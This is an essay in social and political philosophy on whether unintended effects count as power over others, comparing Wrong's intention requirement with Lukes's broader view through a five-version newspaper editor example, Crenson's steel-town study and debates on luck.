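# Does unintended influence count as power over others? Intended and incidental effects in social theory and in AI safety

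## Ends, means, side effects and accidents

Power over others is the capacity to affect what other people do, want, believe or can choose. Those who have it also affect people without meaning to. A newspaper that sets out to sell copies, for example, may also swing an election. Social theorists disagree about whether such unintended effects count as power. The sociologist Dennis Wrong limited the word to intended effects, but the social theorist Steven Lukes does not. A similar question has come up in AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Researchers in that field use diagrams of cause and effect to separate the variables an AI system has reason to control from those it merely affects. A system that picks news stories to hold people's attention may also shift their politics, which raises the question of whether to treat that shift as manipulation or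 as a by-product.

### Power over people and power to do things

Writers use "power" to mean both power over people and power to do things, and *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has the standard examples of each. Max Weber and Robert Dahl defined power over people. For Weber, it was the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his will "despite resistance". For Dahl, A has power over B so far as A can get B to do what B would not have done otherwise. Thomas Hobbes used the broader sense of power to do things when he defined power as a person's present means to some future good. Hanna Pitkin supported this sense by pointing out that the word is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, "to be able". A person can have this kind of power without having power over anyone, as when a castaway is able to light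 a fire.

Theorists dispute how "power to" and "power over" are related. Some treat power over others as one kind of power to, the ability to impose one's will on people. Pitkin thought they were separate concepts. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that they are two aspects of a single concept of social power, because what a person is able to do also depends on relations with other people. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, remarks that even lifting a boulder can depend on these relations, since the neighbours have to be willing to let you lift it. Which view is right matters little here. A newspaper editor plainly has the power to choose what goes on the front page, but it is disputed how much power over her readers comes with it.

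The phrase "power over" need not imply any wrong, although it sounds negative and many writers who use it are interested in domination. Abizadeh notes that people may welcome the power someone else has over them, or benefit from it.

Having power also differs from exercising it. Lukes calls power "a potentiality, not an actuality", and says its holder may never use it. John Stuart Mill deplored the power Victorian law gave him over his wife. He could decline to use it but could not give it up, so on Abizadeh's account he still had it.

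Not every effect a person causes is an exercise of power. Abizadeh borrows the case of a man who takes out his wallet to give alms and is then robbed. The thief would have left him alone if he had kept the wallet in his pocket, so he helped to cause the robbery, but it would be odd to say that he exercised power over the thief. If the man is instead an undercover police officer who shows his wallet to draw out a known mugger, he does exercise power, even though the gesture and the robbery are the same, because he gets the mugger to do what he wanted. Abizadeh thinks that power requires more than causing something to happen, though he does not think it requires intention.

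### One front page, five editors

Suppose that a few months before a mayoral election, the editor of a town's only daily paper replaces the council business on the front page with the previous day's crimes, including photographs and street names. Readers become more afraid, and two thousand of them who would otherwise have voted for the sitting mayor vote for a challenger who promises more police. The page, the fear and the two thousand votes are the same in every version of the case that follows. The versions differ in what the editor wanted, what she knew, and how the page came to have its effect.

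1. She wants readers to turn against the sitting mayor, and would count that as a success in itself. She picks crime stories because she thinks frightened people will vote for more police.
2. She wants to sell papers. She has worked out that frightened people will buy one every morning to see what happened overnight. She knows that some of them will also vote differently, and does not care who wins.
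3. She wants to sell papers, and expects the street names to do it, because people like reading about places they know. She also expects the page to frighten readers and change some votes. Sales do rise because of the street names, and would have risen just as much if everyone had stayed calm.
4. She has the same plan as in version 3, but it never crosses her mind that the page might frighten anyone. The letters that readers sent in after an earlier crime series would have told her, and she did not look at them.
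5. She looks at everything. She tries the page out on several hundred readers, and it leaves them calmer, because they see how few streets appear on it. Then a freak storm cuts off the town's electricity for weeks, and in the dark the same page frightens people. Nobody could have known.

In version 1, the changed votes are the editor's end, an effect she acts to bring about for its own sake. The fear is her means, an effect she brings about because it helps to produce something else. Ends and means are both intended effects. In version 3, the fear and the votes are foreseen side effects, because she expected them but they were neither her end nor her means. In versions 4 and 5, they are unforeseen effects. Version 4 is carelessness, since she could have found out, and only version 5 is an accident in the strict sense. Incidental influence is any effect of an action on other people that was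 neither its end nor its means, whether or not the agent foresaw it.

In version 2, the fear is a means and the votes are a foreseen side effect. Whether that editor influenced her readers on purpose therefore depends on which effect is meant. Someone worried about fear in the town will group her with the editor in version 1, while someone worried about the election has to group her with the editor in version 3. A test of intention is incomplete until it specifies the effect, because the same act can have both intended and unintended effects.

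A rough way to tell a means from a side effect is to ask whether the plan would still work without the effect. If readers had stayed calm, the plan in version 2 would have failed and the plan in version 3 would have been unaffected. Moral philosophers have long used the same contrast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* compares a terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve, with a tactical bomber, who attacks a military target and expects civilians to die. Both may be equally certain of killing the same number. According to the doctrine, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, causing a harm as a side effect is sometimes permissible even when causing it as a means would be wrong.

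### Where the lines blur

Wanting an effect is not enough to make it intended. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, imagines a woman who is considering asking her supervisor for the Fourth of July off to watch her son march in a parade. She notices that the request would also distract the supervisor from a colleague's poor work, and she would be glad of that. The distraction would still be only a side effect, because she would not be asking in order to cause it. Similarly, the editor in version 3 might be delighted with the new mayor without having intended the votes.

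The adverb "intentionally" also covers more than the verb "intend". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of a man paid to pump water into a house's cistern, who learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. He poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intended nor wanted to harm anyone. In that usage, the editor in version 3 frightens her readers intentionally. To avoid confusion, this report uses "intended" only for ends and means.

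The line between a means and a side effect can also be disputed. The editor in version 2 could object that she only needed people to check the paper every morning, not to be afraid, and that their fear was therefore a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and they have not agreed on a solution. Her objection is weak, because on her own theory the fear is what sends readers to the newsstand, but it shows how far a classification can depend on how an agent describes her plan.

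Onlookers' moral judgments also affect how they describe an action. Joshua Knobe's research found that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on double effect gives an example. If someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five workmen and onto a track where it kills one, most people call the death a side effect. If he diverts it to spare a rare wildflower, they are more inclined to say that he meant to kill the man, though his relation to the death is much the same in both cases. Supporters of the defeated mayor will therefore tend to see the editor of version 2, or version 1, where the challenger's supporters see version 3. This makes it hard to establish the editor's aims before judging her.

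### What a test of effects misses, and what a test of aims misses

The front pages, the sales figures, readers' fears and how each reader voted could be identical in all five versions, so a researcher who looked only at effects could not tell the versions apart. If changing other people's votes is enough for exercising power over them, all five editors exercised it, including the one in version 5, who took every precaution and was unlucky. By the same reasoning, the almsgiver exercised power over the thief.

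A test of aims counts the editor as exercising power in version 1, and in version 2 at least as far as the fear goes, but not in the other three. Yet in version 3, where the editor was thinking about street names, the readers are exactly as frightened as in version 1 and the mayor loses by the same two thousand votes. The test also groups her with the editor in version 5, although one of them knew what would happen and went ahead, and the other spent months trying to find out.

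Even defenders of double effect do not excuse every harm that is foreseen but unintended. They hold that such a harm still needs a good enough reason, and plausible versions of the doctrine also require the agent to keep it as small as possible. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine and then defend himself by saying he only foresaw the death. By that standard, the editor in version 3 is open to blame if she could have printed, next to the crimes, figures showing that the town was getting safer, since doing so would not have lost her any sales.

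Criminal lawyers handle the problem by grading what a person knew. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, a person causes a result purposely when he consciously aims to cause it, and knowingly when he is aware that it is practically certain to follow. He causes it recklessly when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and negligently when he should have been aware of such a risk but was not. Frightening readers is not a crime, but the scale fits the editors fairly well. Version 1 is purposeful, as is the fear in version 2. Version 3 is knowing if the editor was sure enough. Version 4 is negligent if her failure to look was a gross departure from what a reasonable editor would do, and version 5 is not even negligent. None of the five versions is reckless, which would require an editor who thinks the page may well frighten people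 and prints it without waiting to find out.

### Why the answer matters

Hayward and Lukes (2012), in *Nobody to Shoot?*, take up the philosopher Peter Morriss's account of three uses for concepts of power. The practical use is finding out who can do what. Brian Barry's example was that the CIA needs to know whom to bribe. The moral use is deciding whom to hold responsible, and the evaluative use is judging how far a society leaves its citizens free from the power of others. How we judge the five editors depends on which of these uses we have in mind.

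A candidate deciding whom to court has little reason to care about the editor's aims. The woman in version 4 doesn't know she can move two thousand votes, which if anything makes her a more attractive target. Version 5 is the exception, because her influence depended on a storm and nobody could have used it deliberately. Aims also matter little in the evaluative use, since a town where one front page can swing an election has a problem regardless of who edits the paper.

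Aims and foresight matter most in judging responsibility, at least when the purpose is to blame. Rozeboom argues that a rational person who takes a foreseen bad effect into account and goes ahead has decided to accept it, even if she did not intend it. The editor in version 3 therefore cannot say that the fear was no part of her decision. Lukes adds that in politics people also hold someone responsible for fixing a problem, and may do so because of the office he holds, even when he did nothing to cause it. Nobody would blame the editor in version 5 for the first weeks of fear, but she is still the person who can change the page.

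Whether an effect is a means or a side effect changes what we should expect the editor to do next time. Suppose a reporter suggests the box of figures showing that crime has fallen, and that it would calm readers. The editor in version 3 has no reason to refuse, but without such a suggestion she will go on frightening people for as long as street names sell papers. The editor in version 2 has a reason to refuse, because calmer readers would buy fewer papers, and she may hide the box on page twelve. The editor in version 1 would also resist it, and if fear stopped changing votes, she would look for something else that did. The editor in version 4 may only need someone to tell her about the effect. If she then prints the same page the next morning, she has become the editor in version 3. So has the editor in version 5 if she keeps the page while the town is still dark.

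## Wrong's case for requiring intention and Lukes's case against

### Russell's definition and what Wrong added

People who think power requires intention usually start from Bertrand Russell's definition of power as "the production of intended effects" in *The Forms of Power* (1938). Russell concluded that power is quantitative. If two men want similar things, and one gets everything the other gets and more, he has more power. But there is no exact way to compare the power of men who succeed at different things. If two artists both want to paint good pictures and grow rich, and one paints the good pictures while the other makes the money, we can't work out which has more power. Russell still thought it easy to say, roughly, that someone who achieves many intended effects has more power than someone who achieves few.

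Russell's definition covers the power to do things as well as power over people, since his artists affect canvases and bank balances. Dennis Wrong wanted to define only power over people. In *Power*, first published in 1979, he defines it as "the capacity of some persons to produce intended and foreseen effects on others" (Wrong 1995). The word "capacity" includes power that nobody is using, and "on others" excludes a painter's effect on her canvas.

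It is less obvious what "foreseen" adds, since people usually expect the effects they aim at. But a schoolboy might write to the prime minister to ask for an extra day's holiday for every school in the country, with no real hope of an answer, and get it. He aimed at the holiday without foreseeing it. If Wrong means that an effect has to be both intended and foreseen, this would not count as power. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Power* (2005), a set of student notes from a course that taught Wrong's definition, follows this strict reading: power "must have both intention and effect". Dissident Voice's *The Social Anatomy and Dynamics of Power* (2022), a popular essay based on Wrong and Lukes, reports a looser view, in which effects that a person foresaw count as an exercise of power even if she did not aim at them.

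The wording of the definition favours the strict reading. If Dissident Voice's report is accurate, however, Wrong applied his definition loosely and required only foresight. The newspaper editor in version 3 printed street names to sell papers and expected them to frighten people as well. She exercised power over her readers by frightening them only on the loose reading.

### Why some effects have to be left out

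Wrong restricts "power" to intended effects mainly because people affect one another all the time. A passenger coughs, and the man next to her changes seats. A shopper takes the last loaf of bread, and a stranger has to eat something else for supper. If changing what someone else does were enough for power, both the passenger and the shopper would be exercising it. The word would then cover all of social life, and nobody could use it to distinguish a landlord or a party boss from anyone else.

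The MIT notes turn this into a sorting procedure that starts with all human action and sets aside whatever takes no account of other people or has no effect on them. The rest is influence, which the notes describe as probably the largest category of social action in the world. Only intended influence counts as power.

In an example from the notes, a hedge separates the gardens of two neighbours, A and B. A behavioural scientist observes that whenever A steps outside, B stops work and goes into his house, and he concludes that A has power over B. On Dahl's definition he seems to be right, because B would otherwise have stayed outside. But A is astonished when the scientist tells him this, because he was not wearing his glasses and had no idea that B was there. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Dahl left intention out of his definition because he could not find a way to measure it, which leads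 to silly results like this one.

Notes on the next lecture in the MIT OpenCourseWare series describe the opposite case, in which a man stands at the roadside and commands the traffic to keep to the right. The drivers do as he intends, but they would have done the same without him. A policeman directing cars at a junction has the same kind of aim, but the drivers act as they do because of him. So a person who gets what he intended has not exercised power either, unless he brought the result about.

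The notes are wrong that leaving out intention would give us effects without causes. A's stepping outside caused B to go indoors, whether or not A knew it, just as thunder causes a dog to hide. The hedge example supports the more modest conclusion that a person can cause someone else to act without exercising power over him.

Wrong also wanted to keep the word narrow because he thought sociologists overrated the diffuse influence of culture and group norms, which gave them what he called an "oversocialized" picture of people. If all influence were power, the greatest power would belong to customs and habits, which nobody in particular wields. Guzzini (1993), writing about international relations, also worries about overloading the concept. He reserves "power" for agents and proposes "governance" for effects that are not due to any particular agent. Unlike Wrong's requirement of intention,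 this distinction does not exclude effects that a particular agent causes by accident.

Lukes agrees that power cannot include every effect. His 1974 essay, reprinted unchanged in *Power* (Lukes, 2005), defined A as exercising power over B when A affects B "in a manner contrary to B's interests". The philosopher Daniel Little, in *Lukes on power*, considers this too generic to be satisfactory on its own, but it does exclude the coughing passenger, assuming that the next seat was just as comfortable. By 2005 Lukes thought the definition too narrow, because people sometimes use their power over others to benefit them. He then preferred to define power as the ability to bring about significant effects, by furthering one's own interests or by affecting other people's for better or worse. The word "significant" excludes trivial powers, such as Lukes's example of his ability to move currents of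 air by speaking.

The argument about coughs and loaves therefore shows that power needs a boundary, but not that the boundary has to be intention. Wrong could reply that his boundary is clearer, because what someone intended is a matter of fact, while people disagree about what is in anyone's interests. Lukes admits this, and says that comparisons of power always involve value judgments. But intentions are also hard to establish, and Dahl gave up on them for that reason.

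The story of the neighbours is persuasive partly because it leaves out why B goes indoors. Suppose B owes A three months' rent and cannot face him. A still isn't wearing his glasses and doesn't know that B is there. Lukes observes that creditors have power over debtors, and that powerful people often produce deference they did not intend. In this version, it is no longer silly to say that A has power over B, and A's eyesight seems irrelevant.

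### When control has results that nobody wanted

People who try to control others also affect them in ways they don't intend. Dissident Voice gives the example of a dominating and overprotective mother who does not intend to "feminize" her son but often does so. In a less dated example, a mother who wants to keep her son safe forbids him to cycle or walk to school alone, and he grows up unable to make a decision without calling her.

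Dissident Voice's account concedes that the effects other people have on us unintentionally, or even unknowingly, may go deeper than their direct efforts to change us. Someone who limits power to intended effects therefore need not think intended effects matter most. On Wrong's definition, the mother exercised power over her son when she kept him off the bicycle, but merely influenced him when she made him dependent on her. This is consistent, but it means that a full description of her power over him would mention the bicycle and omit the dependence that shaped his life. Wrong could answer that a biographer can write about influence as well as power.

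The social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven define power without this restriction. In *The Bases of Social Power* (1959), the power of O, a person or group, over a person P is O's maximum potential ability to influence P, and the influence need not go in the direction O intended. Any attempt by O to move P produces both a force towards what O wants and some resistance. If the resistance is stronger, P moves the other way, which French and Raven call "negative control". One example they give is the contrariness of young children.

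If a father's orders to eat spinach always make his daughter refuse it, he exerts negative control over her. On Russell's definition he has no power over her in this matter, because he never gets the effect he wants, and most parents would probably agree. But if he noticed the pattern, he could get her to eat the spinach by forbidding it. His influence on her would be as strong as before, but he would now be using it intentionally.

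Lukes's account allows for both views of the father. He says that unintended consequences that frustrate someone's aims may be a sign that she lacks the power to control events. He also separates an "effective" exercise of power, in which A makes a difference to what B does, from a "successful" one, in which B does what A wished. He writes that affecting someone becomes control only in a successful exercise. Control in this sense is close to what Wrong means by power, so Lukes's broader category includes Wrong's. To that extent, they disagree about whether to use the word "power" for the broader category or the narrower one. The choice still matters because it affects what a researcher looks for when studying who has power in a town.

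### The steel company that did nothing

Lukes wrote his essay against political scientists, such as Dahl, who studied power by recording who got their way in city decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had already objected that power can also keep a conflict from coming up for a decision. In their view, a person or group that creates barriers to the public airing of conflicts has power, whether it does so "consciously or unconsciously". Lukes went further, arguing that power can shape what people want, so that no conflict arises, and that even those who hold power may not notice it operating. He objected to conceiving of power "narrowly as requiring intention, actual foresight and positive actions".

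Lukes's main evidence is a study by Matthew Crenson of why some American cities were slow to act on air pollution. Crenson compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana, East Chicago and Gary, which were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary didn't do so until 1962. Gary was dominated by a single company, US Steel, which had built the city, and it also had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party.

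According to Crenson, US Steel kept the issue of air pollution from coming up for years, mostly without acting, because people anticipated how it would react. When campaigners approached its executives, they agreed that air pollution was terrible but did nothing to help or hinder the campaign. One campaigner complained that a fight might at least have accomplished something. Crenson also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that the issue tended not to flourish where industry had a reputation for power.

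This argument hardly depends on whether the executives hoped for silence about the air or seldom thought about it. The comparison with East Chicago gives some idea of what would have happened in Gary without a dominant company. Lukes's approach has a practical advantage here, because a researcher can compare two cities more easily than she can find out what executives privately wanted in 1950. The comparison is not conclusive, because the cities also differed in their party organisations, and Lukes accepts that a fuller explanation would have to include other factors.

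Those who think power requires intention can account for part of this case. Anthony de Crespigny, who defines power as getting results in conformity with one's own will, distinguishes "particular intentions", which refer to specific actions, from general ones. US Steel's managers could have had a general intention that politicians should leave the company alone without forming an intention about a particular smoke ordinance.

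General intentions do not cover all of Lukes's examples, however. Pollsters can influence the outcome of an election without intending to. A firm that raises its prices or decides where to invest may open or close opportunities for people it has never heard of, and its directors have no intentions, general or specific, about what those people do. Lukes finds it implausible that none of these effects show the power of those who cause them. Wrong would have to call them influence, although residents of a town that loses its only factory might find that an odd word for what the directors have.

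### Three ways of not knowing what one is doing

Lukes acknowledges that it is hard to explain how someone can exercise power without being aware of it, and he responds by distinguishing three things that person may not know.

People may be mistaken about their own motives. A father who finds fault with every man his daughter brings home may sincerely believe that he is protecting her, when he really wants her never to leave. Lukes compares this to standard Freudian cases. It is hard to establish the real motive when the father and an observer disagree about it, but Lukes points out that this difficulty is familiar and isn't specific to power. Wrong could accept the example too, because if unconscious aims are aims, the father intended to keep his daughter at home without knowing it.

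She may also be unaware of how other people interpret what she does. Suppose a manager wonders aloud whether the firm might be better off in another city, and by the end of the week two of her staff have put their houses up for sale. Lukes sees no particular problem in identifying such cases. An observer can ask the staff why they are selling. But on Wrong's definition, the manager has only influenced them, because she had no idea that anyone would take her seriously.

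Or she may not know the consequences of her action. This is the kind of ignorance that Lukes finds really problematic, and he resolves it by asking whether she could have found out. If she could have but failed to, she exercised power. If she could not have known, because the relevant facts or techniques were not available to anyone, talk of exercising power "appears to lose all its point".

He illustrates the difference with two industries. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine might be accused of exercising the power of life and death over the public. It cannot refute this by showing that its scientists and managers did not know the drug was dangerous, because they could have taken steps to find out. But cigarette companies did not exercise such power over smokers before anyone suspected that smoking might be harmful. The line between the two cases is roughly where criminal lawyers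 put the lower limit of negligence.

Wrong's definition would classify the two industries together. The drug company and the cigarette makers both meant to sell their products, and they may have exercised power over their customers by persuading them to buy, since Wrong counts persuasion as a form of power. But nobody aimed to cause the deaths, so on his definition neither industry exercised the power of life and death.

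Lukes sets this limit because he thinks that saying someone exercised power also means holding her at least partly responsible for certain consequences, which assumes she could have acted differently. He draws on the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who contrasted power with fate. Mills attributed events to fate when they were beyond the control of any group compact enough to identify, powerful enough to make a real difference, and able to foresee the results. For example, smokers' deaths were a matter of fate in this sense before anyone suspected tobacco, because no group could have foreseen them.

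Suppose a cigarette company runs the same factories, places the same advertisements and kills the same number of customers in the year after the first warning as in the year before. Oddly, on Lukes's account, it starts to exercise the power of life and death in the second year, because of research that someone else published. Lukes could reply that the company's options have changed, since it can now look into the danger and withdraw its product. That is a good reason to start blaming the company, but less clearly a reason to say that its power over smokers began that year. Similarly, on Wrong's definition, an editor who has been frightening her readers by accident begins to exercise power when she decides she likes the result, even if she prints the same page as the day before.

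It is also hard to say which kinds of ignorance a person could have remedied. Suppose the only way to discover that a drug was dangerous was to follow ten thousand patients for twenty years. A rich company could have done that, but its customers would not normally expect it to. Lukes acknowledges part of the problem when he says that deciding what someone could have found out involves historical judgments about what people in a given culture could think of. It also involves a judgment about how much trouble the person should have taken, and two researchers who agree on all the facts could disagree about that.

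### The editor who never read her letters

Wrong and Lukes largely agree about four of the five newspaper editors, at least if foresight is enough for Wrong. Both count the editor in version 1, who set out to turn the town against its mayor, as exercising power. In version 2 the editor used fear to sell papers, so Wrong counts the fear whether or not foresight is enough, and he counts the changed votes if foreseen effects count. In version 3 he counts both the fear and the votes if foreseen effects count. Neither theorist counts version 5, where the editor tested the page carefully and a freak storm upset everything.

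Version 1 does expose a weakness in Lukes's 1974 definition. Suppose the challenger turns out to be an excellent mayor. The editor planned the campaign and moved two thousand votes, but she did not act against her readers' interests. Under the 1974 definition, she therefore exercised no power over how they voted, which cannot be right. Lukes's 2005 definition avoids this problem by including effects that benefit people.

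Wrong and Lukes disagree mainly about version 4, where the editor never looked at the letters that would have warned her. On Lukes's view she exercised power over the town, because she could have remedied her ignorance. On Wrong's view she did not, because she neither intended nor foresaw the fear. Yet she edits the only daily paper and her choice of front page decided an election, so an adequate theory of power should account for her influence.

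Wrong's account still applies to the editor, because he defines power as a capacity, and she could have frightened the town on purpose at any time if it had occurred to her. Lukes notes that a definition based on intention can refer either to what a person actually intends or to what she might hypothetically intend. Similarly, *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* gives agents power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. Had the editor read her letters, she could have chosen whether to frighten her readers, so on this view she had the power all along without noticing it.

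On Wrong's account, an editor with the power to frighten a town could frighten it by accident without exercising that power. Similarly, a man with a loaded gun has the power to shoot his neighbour, but if he shoots him by accident while cleaning the gun, we would not say that he exercised his power over him. We would call him negligent and hold him to account. Wrong could likewise blame the editor for carelessness without widening the definition of "power".

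This reply covers many careless agents, but not those who could never have produced the effect by trying. A teacher whose delight in chemistry leads half her class to work in laboratories might put them all off if she tried to recruit them. Even the broadest notion of hypothetical intention leaves out her large effect on their lives, because she could not bring it about at will. The mother who made her son dependent may be another example. If she had knowingly tried to do so, he might have noticed and left home.

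The comparison with the gun also fits the editor less well than it first appears. A gun that goes off during cleaning is a single lapse, whereas the editor frightens people every morning in a town with no other daily paper. Her position may also explain why she doesn't read the letters. Lukes quotes the political scientist James Scott, who suggests that having power means being able to be "more negligent and casual about any single performance". The editor of the only newspaper can leave the post unopened for years, while a shopkeeper who depends on a few customers has to notice when one of them looks unhappy.

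If Scott is right, the people with the most power over others often pay them the least attention, so a test that requires intention or foresight will tend to miss that power. The test could also reward people for staying ignorant of their effects. On the loose reading of Wrong's definition, the editor would begin to exercise power over her readers' fears once she opened her post, so she could avoid the charge by leaving it unopened. *Unintended by Design*, an essay on technology design, makes the related argument that people use the phrase "unintended consequences" to dismiss ethical and political concerns.

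Supporters of Wrong can fairly reply that nobody should be held responsible for everything she causes. Dissident Voice argues that full responsibility for all effects, foreseen or not, would require a divine, all-knowing agent. This is a good objection to a theory that counts every effect, but Lukes's theory does not. He holds the editor responsible for what she could have learned by reading her letters, but doesn't expect her to predict the storm.

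Wrong can therefore say that the careless editor has power and is to blame, but not that her readers are subject to her power on the mornings when she frightens them. That may not matter much to someone judging her character. Her readers have more reason to mind, because their fear is the same whether or not she has thought about it.

### What separates power from causation for Lukes

Because Lukes does not require intention, he uses other conditions to distinguish power from mere causation. There must be an agent, either a person or a group able to act together, who could have acted differently. He does not attribute power to structures or processes. The agent must have caused the other person to think or act differently, and Lukes asks researchers to justify that claim and specify the mechanism. The effect must also have been foreseeable and significant for someone's interests.

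Together these conditions exclude many cases. In Lukes's own example, poor people in a large city cannot find decent housing they can afford. This may result largely from the separate decisions of renters, buyers, lenders, developers and planners, none of whom wanted this outcome or could have prevented it alone. To that extent the problem is structural, and nobody has exercised power. But a landlord who turns away certain tenants does have power over them, and so does a corrupt official. In his view, politicians who could relieve the shortage but don't are also powerful, even if they never meant anyone to go without a home. He warns against what he calls "the paranoid fallacy", the assumption that people can be powerless only because of the machinations of the powerful.

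The condition about mechanisms is the hardest to apply. Little complains that Lukes says very little about the social mechanisms of power, and that he comes closer to analysing how people use the word "power" than to explaining how groups get the resources to prevail. The condition is easier to apply to Gary, because Crenson supplied both the mechanism and a neighbouring city for comparison. In many other cases a researcher would have to find both herself. Without a mechanism, she might see readers grow more fearful after a newspaper changes its front page but be unable to separate the editor's effect from that of a real rise in crime.

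The conditions still admit some cases that look like mere causation, such as that of the almsgiver whose wallet tempted a thief. The almsgiver is an agent who could have acted differently, and his action affected what the thief did. Gaining a few hundred pounds is significant for the thief's interests, and anyone could have foreseen a robbery on a dark street at midnight. The almsgiver therefore seems to have exercised power over the thief under the 2005 definition.

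Lukes could reply that we hold the thief, not the victim, responsible for the robbery, and that power goes with responsibility. This gives the right answer, but only by settling who is responsible before asking who had power. The reasoning would be circular for someone who wants to find the powerful in order to know whom to hold responsible. Hayward and Lukes agree that more than one form of responsibility is relevant to power, so Lukes would also need to say which form he means.

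Lukes also cannot exclude the almsgiver simply because the thief made a free choice. He counts the unintended influence of pollsters among his examples of power, yet voters also choose freely when they read that a candidate is far behind and decide not to waste a vote on him. Like the almsgiver, the pollster unintentionally gives someone a reason to act.

Unintended effects also complicate comparisons of how much power people have. Lukes suggests that, other things being equal, a person who gets what she intends has more power if she also generates significant unintended consequences. Suppose two housing ministers each pass a law to cap rents. One law does only what its author wanted. The other also bankrupts hundreds of small builders, which its author could have foreseen with a week's research. The second minister has affected more lives, and in that sense Lukes is right that her power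 reaches further. But she might much prefer her colleague's law, and if the builders' collapse wrecks her housing plans, it is also a sign of how little control she has. Russell could easily rank the two ministers because he would count only the effects each intended, but this means he would ignore the harm to the builders.

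## Tests that fall between aim and mere effect

### A favourable attitude

A headmaster walks the same corridor every morning out of habit, and the pupils fall silent as he passes. He has never planned this or wondered why it happens, but he likes a quiet corridor. Because he neither intends nor foresees the silence, Wrong would have to call it influence. White (1971), in *Power and Intention*, argues that much of the debate about intention is mistaken because it overrates how far people reason before they act. White still thinks that exercising power normally requires a favourable attitude to the effects, which the headmaster has.

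Abizadeh takes from White the example of a prime minister whose circumstances are too uncertain for her to predict what any of her options will lead to. She follows a rule of thumb or the required procedure, and so intends no particular result. Abizadeh thinks it would be absurd to conclude that being prime minister gives her no power over what happens.

Liking an effect cannot be enough, however. The editor in version 5 might be delighted to learn that the storm had made her front page terrifying, but the effect would still have been an accident. White says only that a favourable attitude is normally necessary, so a further condition is needed to exclude her. Abizadeh, whose own test is close to White's, adds that the attitude must help to explain what the person did. He imagines a film producer who uses his hold over actresses' careers to coerce them into sex. Women on his sets come to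 fear him and defer to his artistic judgment, and years later he goes to prison. He intended neither the deference nor the imprisonment. Abizadeh counts the deference as an exercise of power because the producer wanted it as part of a general wish to subordinate women, and that general wish explains the assaults. The imprisonment does not count, because the producer did not want it, although he caused it.

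The test has more trouble with effects that people regret. Abizadeh borrows the case of a lieutenant whose subordinates adopt his outlook, which he neither intended nor welcomes, because he would like to hear other views. If exercising power requires a favourable attitude to the effect, he exercised none here, although his subordinates' readiness to agree with him seems to show how much power he has. Abizadeh replies that the lieutenant may favour the results as a whole, including that his actions influence his men, while disliking this particular result. Abizadeh says much the same about upper-class people who foresee that their actions help to keep others in misery and would prefer to avoid this, but carry on.

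This reply brings the lieutenant within the test but leaves little outside it. Abizadeh also applies it to the prime minister, who could not foresee the results. An editor who enjoys running a paper that people notice might then have exercised power even in version 5, since she likes her pages to have an effect and accepts whatever follows. This difficulty supports White's conclusion that a criterion as general as a favourable attitude makes a precise analysis of power impossible.

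### Power and luck

People can also welcome a result they did nothing to bring about. In version 3, the challenger becomes mayor because an editor with no interest in the election printed some street names. The challenger gets what she wanted, but it would be strange to infer that she has power over the voters.

*Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out the political theorist Brian Barry's definitions of luck, decisiveness and power before criticising his approach. Your luck is how likely you are to get your way if you do nothing, and your decisiveness is how much trying improves your chances. Suppose a shopkeeper wants the council to keep parking free. If it would do so six times in ten when she stays at home and nine times in ten when she lobbies, her luck is 0.6 and her decisiveness is 0.3. Her power depends on how much opposition she can overcome. To measure it, we would have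 to imagine councils more and more hostile to free parking and ask how many of them she could still sway. Having powerful friends does not add to her power. Similarly, if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

Keith Dowding, who studies power using rational choice theory, extends the idea to whole groups. He calls some groups "systematically lucky" because society is arranged so that they get what they want without having to act. He thinks business owners in capitalist democracies are in this position, since governments that have to win the next election cannot risk moving to a socialist economy. Property developers are also lucky where most of the local population goes along with their plans. To find out whether such a group also has power, we would have to see whether it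 could respond when someone challenged its interests. Dowding's "blame fallacy" is much the same mistake as Lukes's "paranoid fallacy".

Dowding's approach gives a different reading of Gary, the steel town that was slow to clean its air. Residents may have kept quiet because a town that imposed pollution controls by itself could lose jobs to towns that did not. Dowding says they needed controls throughout the United States, and throughout the world if foreign steelmakers then undercut American ones. On this reading, the residents' main difficulty was acting together with people elsewhere. US Steel benefited from that difficulty whether or not it could have defeated an ordinance.

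Lukes and Haglund reply that power has often contributed to a group's difficulties in acting together. American workers find it hard to form unions partly because the law does little to protect them from being fired for it. John Gaventa's study of an Appalachian valley describes how miners struggled against mine owners and eventually acquiesced. Someone who looked at the valley only at the end would find no conflict and might conclude that the owners were lucky. Lukes and Haglund also object that calling luck "systematic" explains nothing. If what society delivers matches a group's interests year after year, chance can hardly be the reason. The match also varies between countries, because those with a social democratic history, such as the Scandinavian countries, distribute income and welfare differently.

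Lukes and Haglund are right that "luck" is a poor name for an advantage that has causes, but Barry's question about what would happen if someone resisted is still a good one. A benefit is not enough to show that power is present, and Lukes and Haglund themselves accept that a researcher has to show this and may not assume it.

Abizadeh proposes telling the two apart by asking whether the outcome would change if the person's preferences changed. You benefit from clean tap water, but if you came to prefer kombucha, the pipes would still carry water, so you have no power over what comes out of them. But if a government keeps taxes low because it knows what a corporation's owner wants and that the corporation would leave if taxes rose, the owner has power over the tax rate without doing anything.

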